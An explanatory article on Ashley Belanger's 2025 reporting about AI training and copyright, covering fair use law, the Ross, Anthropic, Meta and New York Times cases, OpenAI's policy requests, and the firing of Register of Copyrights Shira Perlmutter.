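# Ashley Belanger's coverage of Trump administration AI and copyright policy

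## The reporter and the copyright dispute she covered

Ashley Belanger reports on technology for Ars Technica, a news site owned by the magazine publisher Condé Nast. In 2025 she covered several disputes over how the Trump administration and Congress should treat companies that build artificial intelligence. Two concerned copyright, and the underlying question in both was whether a company may copy books, articles and images without permission to train an AI system. American courts are still working through that question in December 2026.

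Belanger was in the 2020 class of MIT's graduate program in science writing and held a Knight Science Journalism project fellowship in 2020–21. MIT lists her as a senior technology reporter covering innovation at Ars Technica and gives her fields as general science, neuroscience and public health.

On 13 March 2025, Belanger wrote about a request by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that the Trump administration settle the copyright dispute over AI training. On 12 May, she covered the firing of Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. On 11 September, she wrote about a Senate bill that would let AI companies obtain waivers from federal rules. The account below relies on the dates and subjects of these three articles, the underlying documents and other outlets' reports, not on the articles' full text, so it attributes no arguments or quotations to Belanger.

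Her publisher, Condé Nast, has a commercial interest in the question. In August 2024 it announced a multi-year deal that lets OpenAI display content from its magazines, and in February 2025 it joined other publishers in suing the AI developer Cohere for copyright infringement.

### Copying and the four factors

To build a language model, a developer first copies a very large body of text, often including whole books, onto its own machines. Software cuts the text into short pieces and runs them through the model, which at each point predicts the next piece. After each prediction, the software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely next time. The finished model is a file of these numbers, and the developer could then delete the books. But training required making copies of them, usually several, and the Copyright Act reserves that right to the copyright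 owner, even if nothing the finished model writes resembles any of the books.

Developers usually answer with fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. It is a defence, so whoever did the copying must prove that it applies. Judges decide case by case, using four factors from the statute, which Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) list as the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, the amount taken in relation to the whole, and the likely effect on the potential market for the work.

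Suppose a company copies 50,000 novels, trains a model on them, and sells a service that writes new novels on request.

Under the first factor, a judge asks what the copying was for. The company's purpose is commercial, which counts against it, although many commercial uses are fair. Most of the argument is about whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose instead of substituting for the original. The company would say that it copied the novels to extract statistical patterns of language, and that nobody buys a novel for that. The novelists would reply that the output is fiction for the same readers. They have some support from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original will probably fail this factor unless the copier has some other justification.

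The second factor rarely decides a case, but it favours the novelists because copyright protects imaginative work more strongly than factual work. The third also appears to favour them, since the company copied every book in full, but judges also ask whether the copier needed that much and how much of it reached the public. The company can still win on this factor if its service never prints passages from the 50,000 novels.

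The remaining question is harm to the market, which can mean different things. The service might reproduce a novel, or long stretches of one, so that readers need not buy it. Everyone agrees that this counts as harm. The novelists might also say they lost the fee the company should have paid to train on their books. The company will call this circular, because it owes a fee only if it needed permission, which is the question in dispute. Or the service might produce thousands of new thrillers that copy nobody's sentences but still draw readers away from the original writers, which lawyers call market dilution. Copyright has never protected a genre or a style, so one can see this as ordinary competition, of the kind a good writing school also creates. The counterargument is that the service, unlike a writing school, can produce a novel in minutes.

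No formula combines the four factors, so two judges can agree on every fact about the imaginary company and still disagree about whether it broke the law.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

When Belanger's March and May articles appeared, only one American court had applied these factors to AI training, in a case between Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence that did not involve a chatbot. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross, a start-up that has since closed, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's plain-language question with passages from court opinions.

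Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described how Ross trained its program. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, using thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the legal questions. Each memo had one question and four to six passages from opinions, which the contractor graded from "great" down to "irrelevant". The program learned from these memos which kinds of passages answer which kinds of questions. It generated no text of its own and showed users only extracts from court opinions, which are not under copyright.

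Judge Stephanos Bibas heard the case in the federal trial court in Delaware. In 2023 he largely left the dispute for a jury, but on 11 February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and had no fair use defence. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, called it the first US court decision on fair use and AI training data. Bibas found that the first and fourth fair use factors favoured Thomson Reuters and that the second and third favoured Ross. According to a note by another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, Ross won the third because no headnote appeared in its output. On the fourth, Bibas found that Ross's product threatened both Westlaw's existing business and Thomson Reuters's opportunity to license its data.

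The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. Ross had argued that training was a different use from publishing. The judges treated the training as a step toward a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work...* (2026). There was unusually good evidence that the products competed. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. At the hearing in June, Ross's lawyer conceded that to a user the two products were "at some level" the same, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

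*First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) identifies the main differences between the Ross case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which affect how far the ruling reaches: Ross's system was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with the owner of the material. The headnotes' modest creativity helped Ross, and Ross still lost, so a novelist would start from a stronger position. But a general-purpose chatbot does not compete with any one novel in the way Ross competed with Westlaw, and the court's reasoning relied heavily on that competition.

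Readers of the opinion have split along familiar lines. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The critics include Authors Alliance, which objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) partly because it thinks the judges misapplied the "merger" doctrine to headnotes. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, takes the ruling to mean that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging, which seems too broad. The judges summed up their holding more narrowly, saying that Ross used original material for a highly similar purpose in the hope of becoming a direct competitor.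 They also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported, though the copyright lawyers in that report expected others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost at once.

Ross asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December 2026. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses Rehearing* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ross now plans to go to the Supreme Court. The justices choose which cases they hear and may well decline this one.

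### The Anthropic and Meta decisions

The first rulings on generative AI came in June 2025, after Belanger's first two articles and before her third. Two judges on the same federal trial court in northern California issued them within days of each other. Both AI companies won on the question of training, but the judges' reasons are hard to reconcile.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude, Anthropic's language model. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use and highly transformative. He dismissed the concern about competing books, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write. But he ruled separately on the library of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded and kept. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) summarizes the outcome in its headline: training was fair use, building pirate libraries "not so much". Anthropic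 then settled for $1.5 billion, and Mills dates the court's approval to July 2026. Mills also calls the sum a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. This is a little misleading, because Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, and it was the piracy that exposed the company to damages. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review his reasoning in that case.

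Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar suit over Meta's Llama models. He too ruled for the company, but mainly because the authors had brought the wrong arguments. They had not shown that Llama could reproduce meaningful amounts of their books, and he rejected their claim to lost training fees as circular. He thought the strongest argument was market dilution, but they had offered almost no evidence of it. He criticised Alsup for dismissing that argument, and he expected that training on protected books without permission would be unlawful in many cases.

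The imaginary novel-writing company might win before Alsup, but it might lose before Chhabria if the novelists presented sales figures. Bibas counted lost licensing opportunities as harm, which both California judges refused to do. Neither June decision binds any other judge, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that each addressed a particular use on a particular set of evidence.

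The next big test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of copyright suits against OpenAI. By October 2026 OpenAI's side had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief opposing the request. It argues that training is not transformative, that a healthy market in training licences already exists, that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against a developer, and that Stein should not rely on the Anthropic and Meta decisions. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, describes the same case as the latest and most important opportunity to resolve the matter, and argues that training is fair use. The Third Circuit's ruling does not bind Stein, because his court is under a different appeals court, but he may find it persuasive.

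Fair use also has defenders outside the industry, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Writing for the group in *EFF to Courts*, Noble and McSherry (2026) recall that film studios once told Congress and the courts that the video recorder would ruin them, and that the Supreme Court declined to rewrite copyright law in response. They want judges to be as wary of the hype about AI. The comparison is a fair warning about predictions of ruin, but it does not settle much about training, since video recorders did not make new films.

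As of 5 November 2026 the question remained open, according to Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

### The Copyright Office

The US Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress. It mostly registers creators' works and issues certificates for them. The owner of an American work generally must register it, or be refused registration, before suing for infringement. The Office also has a duty to advise Congress and to give information and assistance to courts and other parts of government, so it studies new technologies and publishes long reports on them. Its May 2025 report on AI training concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not.

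Such a report is not law, and judges are free to disagree with it. Congress wrote the four factors into the statute and left judges to apply them. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which gave judges even less reason to treat an agency's view as binding. They may still find it persuasive, especially where the agency has specialist knowledge and has argued its position carefully. The Office's analysis mattered more than usual in May 2025 because judges with generative AI cases had few other detailed analyses to consult. The only court ruling on AI training at that point was the Ross decision, which concerned a search engine.

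## OpenAI's request and the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to include in an "AI Action Plan", a statement of the new administration's policy on artificial intelligence. NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected the responses, posted 10,068 of them. OpenAI submitted its response on 13 March, and Belanger (2025) covered it the same day in *OpenAI declares AI race "over" if training on copyrighted works isn't fair use*. The headline accurately reports OpenAI's warning, but the company's request to the government was more modest.

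### From Chinese data to American fair use

Copyright takes up less than two of the submission's 15 pages. The rest is about state AI laws, exports, infrastructure and the government's use of AI.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, argued that training is already fair use under existing law because OpenAI's models extract patterns from works and the company trains them not to reproduce those works for the public. He credited fair use with much of America's success in AI. In the European Union, by contrast, rights holders can opt out of having their works mined for data, and Britain was then considering a similar rule. Lehane argued that opt-outs make the supply of data unpredictable and hurt small companies most.

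The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a model called R1. Lehane considered it no better than several American models, but he took it as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He argued that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted works whatever Western law says, and probably have most of them already. A ruling against fair use would therefore restrict only American companies, and authors would gain little because their works would end up in Chinese models anyway. American companies would then fall behind, because more data makes better models. He concluded that if Chinese developers have unlimited data and Americans lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

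The claim about Chinese developers is plausible, though Lehane supported it only with general remarks about state backing and China's attitude to intellectual property. The claim that losing fair use means losing the data is weaker, because a company without a fair use defence can still buy licences, which the copyright section never mentions. To show that the race would be over, OpenAI needed to establish that it could not license enough material at an affordable price and that this handicap would outweigh America's other advantages, such as its access to better chips, but Lehane did not try to establish either point.

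He also wrote in the copyright section that American law gives innovators a "balanced and predictable framework". Six pages earlier, he had listed the United States among the democracies that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute", a gap he said China could exploit through "copyright arbitrage". Both descriptions are defensible, since the fair use statute does not mention AI. But OpenAI would have had less reason to write to the White House if it had found the framework predictable.

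OpenAI asked the government to stop other countries from imposing stricter copyright rules on American AI companies and to track how much data those companies could obtain. It also wanted more access to government-held data, and it asked the government to monitor domestic policy debates and lawsuits, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk". Lehane wrote that government data would be particularly important if copyright rules came to restrict training, which seems inconsistent with his warning that the race would by then be lost.

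Only the last request concerned American courts, and OpenAI did not ask for a declaration that training is fair use. The plan could not have made one with any legal effect, although TechSpot's report on the submission raised the possibility that it would "classify AI training as fair use". The administration could only ask Congress to change the law or try to persuade the judges.

### Google and the rights holders

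Google made its own request on the same day, in a submission with a single paragraph on copyright under a heading about "fair learning" (Google, 2025). It argued that fair use and similar exceptions let developers train on publicly available works without much effect on the owners, and without long and unpredictable negotiations. This argument about the difficulty of negotiating is easier to defend than OpenAI's. Google also thought that America's lead was not assured, but it did not claim that copyright would decide the outcome. Its blog summary kept the phrase "fair learning" but left out the word "copyright".

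Rights holders responded a day later. In its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), the Copyright Alliance urged the administration to respect longstanding copyright law. AI Progress (2025), a coalition that includes OpenAI and Google, asked for nearly the same thing, stressing the "essential role" of existing American copyright law. Both sides wanted the law left alone because each believed it would win under it.

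Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, made the most direct call for an official endorsement of fair use. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025) wanted the plan to "explicitly affirm" the importance of fair use for AI training. He has argued since 2009 that copying a work to analyse it, without passing its expression on to the public, should generally be fair use.

### What the plan left out

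The administration published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommendations, none of them on copyright. Of OpenAI's four copyright requests, the plan came closest to meeting the one for government data, since it called for new scientific datasets and secure access to restricted federal data. OpenAI got no commitment on the lawsuits. The lack of copyright provisions did little harm to the AI companies, because two California judges had ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training a month earlier. Rights holders could take some comfort that the plan did not endorse the AI companies' position.

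Any relief was brief, because in a speech the same day President Trump said that it was "not doable" to run a successful AI program while paying for every article and book it learned from. He compared training with a person reading a book. Trump clearly favoured the AI companies, but his speech did not change the law, and saying that payment is impractical is different from saying that the law does not require it.

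Belanger's March article came out four months before the plan, so it could not cover the omission or Trump's remarks.

### The Justice Department's brief

Pressure for the government to enter the lawsuits continued after the plan. In October, Schliep (2025) reported in *Tech-Backed Group Wants DOJ's Help In AI Copyright Cases* that an organization backed by major technology companies had urged the Justice Department to intervene.

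In March 2026 the White House set out its position on AI and copyright in the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) quotes and summarizes the copyright passages. The White House said that training on copyrighted material does not in itself violate copyright law, but that creators deserve protection from AI outputs that infringe their work. It encouraged Congress to consider licensing frameworks or collective rights systems, through which many owners can license their works together, but it did not want such a law to address when a developer needs a licence.

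The Department filed its statement on 1 September 2026 in the group of suits against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. A statement of interest is a brief giving the government's view in a case to which it is not a party, and the Department can file one without the judge's permission. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) described the Department's statement as apparently the government's first brief in the AI training suits. OpenAI had asked the government to weigh in nearly eighteen months earlier. The request may not have caused the filing, since others had lobbied for the same thing and the president had made his own view clear.

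The Department's argument depends on distinguishing training from outputs. It describes three stages in the making and use of a chatbot. The developer collects and stores works, then copies them again to train the model, and later the model answers users' questions. The Department took a position only on training. If OpenAI copied a *New York Times* investigation into its training data, and ChatGPT later printed eight paragraphs of it for a user, the Department would consider these two separate uses that a judge must assess separately. The *Times* might win damages for the eight paragraphs and still have no claim over the training.

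Case law supports this approach. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court told judges to look at the specific use the copyright owner challenges. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Stein, approved Google's scanning of books for a search engine. It separately considered the search function, the short extracts shown to users and the copies given to libraries.

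Once a judge separates the stages, most of the fair use analysis favors OpenAI. The company copies articles to teach a model statistical patterns, a purpose far from a newspaper's aim of informing readers. Because training itself shows the public nothing, a training copy cannot replace a newspaper. The Department added that even outputs that compete with the *Times* do no relevant harm unless they are substantially similar to its articles.

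This last point conflicts with Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution in the Meta case, which the Department attacked at length. It pointed out that Chhabria had developed the theory without full argument from the parties and then ruled for Meta anyway. It also recalled that the young Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and argued that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published. The example has the same weakness as Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because one novelist cannot flood a market. The Copyright Office had endorsed a similar theory in its May 2025 report, and the Department called the reasoning "threadbare" in a footnote.

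The brief makes a milder version of OpenAI's argument about China. The Department said that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property. It took no position on whether this would be an "existential threat" to the industry, or on whether licensing was feasible, a point Trump had been so sure about. It put more weight on competition at home, arguing that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees and that the money would largely subsidize "old mainstream media companies". The concern about small developers is reasonable, but the complaint about old media has little to do with fair use, since the statute does not give established newspapers weaker rights than start-ups.

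### Is it sound law?

Sag thinks it mostly is. He says the Department's reasoning matches earlier decisions on search engines and plagiarism detectors, in which courts allowed copying as an intermediate step because the finished product did not ordinarily pass the copied expression on to the public. He would have liked the Department to go further on licensing. He argues that collective licensing can handle millions of works, as it does in music, but not the billions that a leading model needs.

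Sag's main objection is that the Department separates training from outputs too strictly. He imagines a model trained only on the *Harry Potter* novels that reliably produces new stories closely reproducing Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He says it would be very artificial not to count those stories as evidence about the copying that made them possible. He would analyse the two uses separately but let a developer's conduct at the output stage affect the verdict on training. This seems right, and it would probably do OpenAI little harm if ChatGPT rarely reproduces its training data.

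The Department does not consistently separate training from outputs. It calls possible market harm from future outputs "simply not relevant" to the training question, yet it counts what people do with outputs, such as writing stories, composing songs and editing articles, among the public benefits of training. If a judge may consider the future benefits of a model, it is hard to see why the judge should ignore the future harm. The Department could reply that competition from articles that copy nothing is not a copyright injury at any stage. That may well be correct, but that argument does not depend on separating training from outputs.

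The Third Circuit's decision in the Ross case, four weeks after the brief, also complicates the Department's argument. The judges assessed the training by the product it led to. Stein could accept that ruling and still find for OpenAI, whose chatbot is a less direct competitor, but he would have trouble also holding that the product is irrelevant to the training.

### The publishers' answer and the court

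OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organizations asked Stein for summary judgment on 4 September. According to PPC Land, OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Both figures could be correct, because OpenAI's measures outputs and the publishers' measures copying for training. OpenAI's count would not include close paraphrases.

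The *Times* disputes that training is harmless in itself. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) summarizes the newspaper's argument that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its work at scale to build commercial substitutes for it. The *Times* says the Anthropic and Meta rulings do not apply, because the authors in those cases never showed that the models' outputs competed with their books. It wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit instead, the same two courts the Department relies on heavily.

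The news publishers also object to retrieval-augmented generation, which the government's brief does not address. In this practice, a chatbot fetches documents or web pages and draws on them for its answer. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes the publishers' 76-page filing of 23 October, which challenges both this practice and training. A reader who gets the substance of this morning's article from a chatbot may not visit the newspaper's site, so the publishers' claim of substitution is more direct here than it is for training. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position, telling the court that the training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably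 was not.

OpenAI has made use of the government's support. On 30 October it published extracts from 20 filings that it presented as backing fair use, listing the government's last. The filings included the *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), although Sag filed in support of neither party. He favours OpenAI on training, which he calls "profoundly transformative", and rejects market dilution. But he allows that some indirect substitution could count as harm in the right circumstances, and that it may matter whether a developer had lawful access to the works.

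On 6 November, Stein approved the filing of 56 outside briefs. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge and the American Library Association among OpenAI's supporters, and the actors' and writers' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz among the plaintiffs' supporters. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which filed one of the briefs, counted 52 a few days earlier and found that most favoured the copyright owners.

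The government's filing has no more formal authority than the others, and Sag notes that Stein is free to ignore it. According to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), the parties had finished their written arguments on summary judgment by late November, and Stein had not yet scheduled a hearing.

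## The firing of Shira Perlmutter

President Trump moved to fire Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, two months after OpenAI asked the White House to weigh in on copyright lawsuits. The White House dismissed her by email on 10 May 2025, a day after she released a long report on AI training. Perlmutter, a lawyer who had earlier worked for Time Warner and the recording industry, had been Register of Copyrights since October 2020. Belanger covered the news on 12 May in *Copyright Office head fired after reporting AI training isn't always fair use*.

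The title describes the report fairly and gets the order of events right. Many readers will take "after" to mean "because", but the evidence that the report led to the firing is weaker than the one-day gap between them suggests. The word "fired" is also open to dispute, since Perlmutter sued and the administration was still asking a court in October 2026 to let it remove her.

### The training report

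The U.S. Copyright Office began its work on AI training in August 2023 with a call for public comments, which drew more than 10,000 replies. Its 108-page *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025), written by Perlmutter's staff, applies the four fair use factors to generative AI but does not predict the outcome of any lawsuit.

On the first factor, the Office thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection "will often be transformative", but how transformative depends on what the developer does with the model. If a company trains an audio model on commercial recordings to remove distortion from recordings, the purpose is new. If the company uses the model to sell a service that makes new songs for the same listeners, the Office would call the use "at best, modestly transformative". The Office saw hardly any transformation in training an image model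 on a popular cartoon so that it can draw the cartoon's characters. Effective filters against such outputs strengthen the developer's case.

The Office rejected two arguments that AI companies often make. The first is that training is "non-expressive" because it only extracts statistical patterns. The Office replied that language models learn how writers choose and arrange words across whole documents, and that this is the essence of expression. The second is that training is like human learning. The Office answered that a student may not copy every book in the library either, and that people remember books imperfectly, while a developer makes perfect copies and produces a model that writes at superhuman speed. The library example works well against a developer that used pirated books, but less well against one that bought them. Judge Alsup accepted the comparison with human learning six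 weeks later.

The most contentious pages concern market harm. The Office counted lost sales, as when a chatbot reproduces a work or summarizes a news article so fully that the reader no longer needs it. It also accepted market dilution as a harm, though it admitted that this was "uncharted territory". It argued that the statute refers to any effect on the market for a work, and that thousands of machine-made romance novels would reduce sales of the human-written ones used in training. It also counted the harm from models that imitate an author's style, which is the weakest step in the analysis. Anyone may lawfully imitate a style, so it is odd to treat the resulting competition as a copyright injury unless the copying of whole books during training makes the difference. The Office seems to have thought that it does, but it did not argue the point at length.

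The Office was more careful about lost licensing fees. To answer the objection that this kind of harm is circular, it followed older cases and counted only licensing markets that already exist or are likely to develop. Its examples of existing markets included Shutterstock, a stock photograph company that reportedly made $104 million from AI licensing in one year, and OpenAI's deal with Belanger's publisher, Condé Nast. For old blog posts and online reviews, finding the owners might cost more than the works are worth. Where licensing cannot work, the Office said, there is no market to harm and the fourth factor may favour the developer. A company could therefore have a good defence for copying restaurant reviews but not for copying stock photographs.

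The Office concluded that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works "should weigh against fair use without being determinative". Courts have doubted whether a copier's bad faith matters, but in those cases the copier had merely gone ahead after the owner refused permission. The Office considered piracy worse because owners have a right to control access to their works, even when someone wants to make fair use of them.

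Taking the factors together, the U.S. Copyright Office expected noncommercial research to be fair use if the model cannot reproduce parts of the works. It thought fair use unlikely where a developer copies expressive works from pirate sites to generate competing material when the developer could reasonably have bought licences. Many cases fall in between. In its conclusion the Office went a little further, writing that commercial use of "vast troves" of works to produce competing expressive content "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially where the access was illegal. "Established" is too strong, because forty pages earlier the Office had described market dilution as uncharted.

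The Copyright Office's recommendations were mild. It wanted the government to leave the licensing market alone for now. If licensing failed for some kinds of work, Congress could consider extended collective licensing, in which one organization licenses all the works in a sector unless their owners withdraw them. The Office opposed compulsory licenses, which set the price by law. It also disliked requiring owners to opt out of training, since copyright normally requires the user to ask first. OpenAI had also objected to opt-outs, for nearly the opposite reason.

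The Office had helped form the government's position in earlier fair use cases, including *Warhol*. In its September 2026 brief, the Justice Department disagreed with the Office on market dilution and competition. The Office had already responded to the concern about small developers, saying that licensing is always easier for companies with more money and that antitrust law is a better way to address the problem.

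### Three days in May

Trump fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, on Thursday 8 May. President Obama had appointed Hayden in 2016, and she had appointed Perlmutter. Robert Newlen took over as acting Librarian. Perlmutter released the training report on Friday. On Saturday Trent Morse, an official in the White House personnel office, wrote to her that her position "is terminated effective immediately". Judge Florence Pan recounts these events in *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling on Perlmutter's request to stay in office.

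Trump then named Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General and his former defence lawyer, as acting Librarian. Blanche named Paul Perkins, another Justice Department official, as acting Register. Frankfurt Kurnit's *The May Massacre* tentatively dates Blanche's appointment to 12 May, the day of Belanger's article. Two people now claimed each post. Perlmutter kept working and later told the court that, to her knowledge, no official at the Library had recognized Blanche.

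### Why Trump fired her

The argument that Perlmutter was fired because of the report starts with the timing. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman from New York, immediately accused Trump of firing her for refusing to "rubber-stamp Elon Musk's efforts to mine troves of copyrighted works". Musk owned the AI company xAI and was then leading Trump's campaign to cut the federal government, so he had a motive and access to the president. But Morelle was inferring Musk's involvement from the timing. Frankfurt Kurnit thought he might not be "far off the mark" but added no evidence.

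Trump's later remarks offer some support. In July 2025 he dismissed payment as "not doable", which is hard to reconcile with the Office's enthusiasm for licensing. Perlmutter's side cited his statements after the firing as evidence that he disagreed with her. They do show that, but they cannot show that he had read or heard about the 108-page legal report within a day of its release.

The main difficulty for this explanation is that Trump fired Hayden before the report came out, so its release cannot have been why he fired her. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said instead that Hayden had pursued diversity programs and put inappropriate books in the library for children. (The Library of Congress is a research library and does not lend books to the public.) Once Trump had decided to take over the Library, replacing Perlmutter, a senior official Hayden had chosen, was an obvious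 next step. His choice of two Justice Department officials as replacements also suggests that he wanted control of the institution. At the time, he was also removing officials elsewhere for reasons unrelated to copyright, including members of the boards that oversee labour relations and consumer product safety.

It is also possible that Perlmutter rushed the report out because she expected to be fired. Hayden was fired on Thursday, and Perlmutter released the report on Friday in a "pre-publication version", with the final text to follow. The Office said members of Congress and others had been asking for it, which may be the whole explanation. But if she did hurry, the one-day gap between the report and her firing is weak evidence of Trump's motives.

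The White House did not publicly explain Perlmutter's dismissal, and Morse's email gave no reason. Trump soon reposted a message by the conservative lawyer Mike Davis that linked to a news story about the firing and warned that "tech bros" would now try to steal creators' copyrights. This was a strange message to share if Trump had fired her as a favour to Musk, although he may not have read it closely.

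The government's lawyers were no more forthcoming. In the statement of facts in his *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction*, filed with the Supreme Court, Solicitor General Sauer (2025) noted Perlmutter's allegation about the report without confirming or denying it, and gave no other reason for the firing. Little can be inferred from this, because the government's position was that it did not need a reason.

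Perlmutter's firing probably had more than one cause. Trump's move against the Library of Congress would have threatened her job whatever she published, and the report may have affected when she was fired or removed any hesitation about firing her. Musk's personal involvement is the least supported explanation.

### The lawsuit

Perlmutter sued on 22 May 2025. Her case depends on whether Blanche was ever lawfully the acting Librarian, not on why Trump fired her. Both sides accept that the president may remove the Librarian at will, and that a lawful Librarian may remove the Register at will. A permanent Librarian needs the Senate's approval, which Blanche did not have for that post. Trump relied instead on the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets a president temporarily fill certain vacancies with someone the Senate has already approved for another job. The Act covers an "Executive agency",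 and Perlmutter argued that the Library of Congress is not one.

Judge Timothy Kelly, in the federal trial court in Washington, refused three times to protect Perlmutter's job while her case went on, the last time on 20 August, as Publishers Weekly's *On Third Attempt, Copyright Chief Again Denied Injunctive Relief* reported. He did not decide whether the firing was lawful. An injunction at that stage requires "irreparable harm", meaning harm that a later victory could not undo, and Kelly thought temporarily losing the office did not qualify.

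On 10 September the D.C. Circuit disagreed by two votes to one and barred Blanche, Perkins and several White House officials from interfering with Perlmutter's work while her appeal continued. Pan, joined by Judge Michelle Childs, found the firing probably unlawful because federal statutes repeatedly list the Library of Congress separately from executive agencies. If the Vacancies Act did not cover the Library, Blanche could not have become acting Librarian and had no power to replace Perlmutter.

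The training report mattered in Pan's discussion of harm. Back pay can normally make up for a wrongful dismissal, but Pan considered this case extraordinary because Perlmutter alleged that the president had punished an adviser to Congress for her advice. Pan called this "akin to the President trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk". Congress was then considering AI and copyright, and money could not replace the advice it would miss.

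For most of the opinion, Pan described the president's motive as something Perlmutter alleged, but she once wrote that Perlmutter "can likely establish" that Trump's disapproval of her work for Congress motivated the removal. This is the closest any judge has come to endorsing the causal reading of Belanger's headline. Pan was making a prediction on an emergency motion, before any trial, and she did not discuss the alternative explanations. A firmer finding may not follow, since the case could end with a ruling on Blanche's appointment alone.

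Judge Justin Walker dissented. He argued that the Register exercises executive power by issuing regulations and deciding applications for copyright registration, and he cited the D.C. Circuit's own 2024 description of the Library as "squarely a component of the Executive Branch" when it regulates copyright. In two recent cases, the Supreme Court had let Trump keep executive officials out of office while they challenged their removal. The Court had reasoned that the government suffers more when a removed official continues to exercise power than a wrongly removed official suffers from being out of work. Walker thought Perlmutter should therefore stay out of office during her case, even if she was likely to win it.

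Walker has a point about the law clerk. A clerk advises a judge and has no power over anyone else, whereas the Register can refuse an application and, as Sauer stressed, give legal interpretations that bind the board that sets certain copyright royalties. Sauer added that if the Librarian were a legislative officer, the Librarian could not constitutionally have appointed Perlmutter. These are serious constitutional arguments, but they do not rebut Pan's reading of the Vacancies Act, because the Library could exercise executive power and still fall outside the statute's definition of an executive agency. In that case, Trump could fire the Librarian but would need the Senate's help to install a new one.

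The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case on 1 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denied Rehearing in Copyright Chief Reinstatement Case* (2025). Later that month Sauer asked the Supreme Court to suspend the injunction, partly because of the confusion over who ran the Office. Authors need valid registrations to sue, and at least one litigant was already arguing that the Office's actions were void because Trump had validly removed Perlmutter. Sauer did not endorse that argument, but he cited it as a reason for the justices to intervene.

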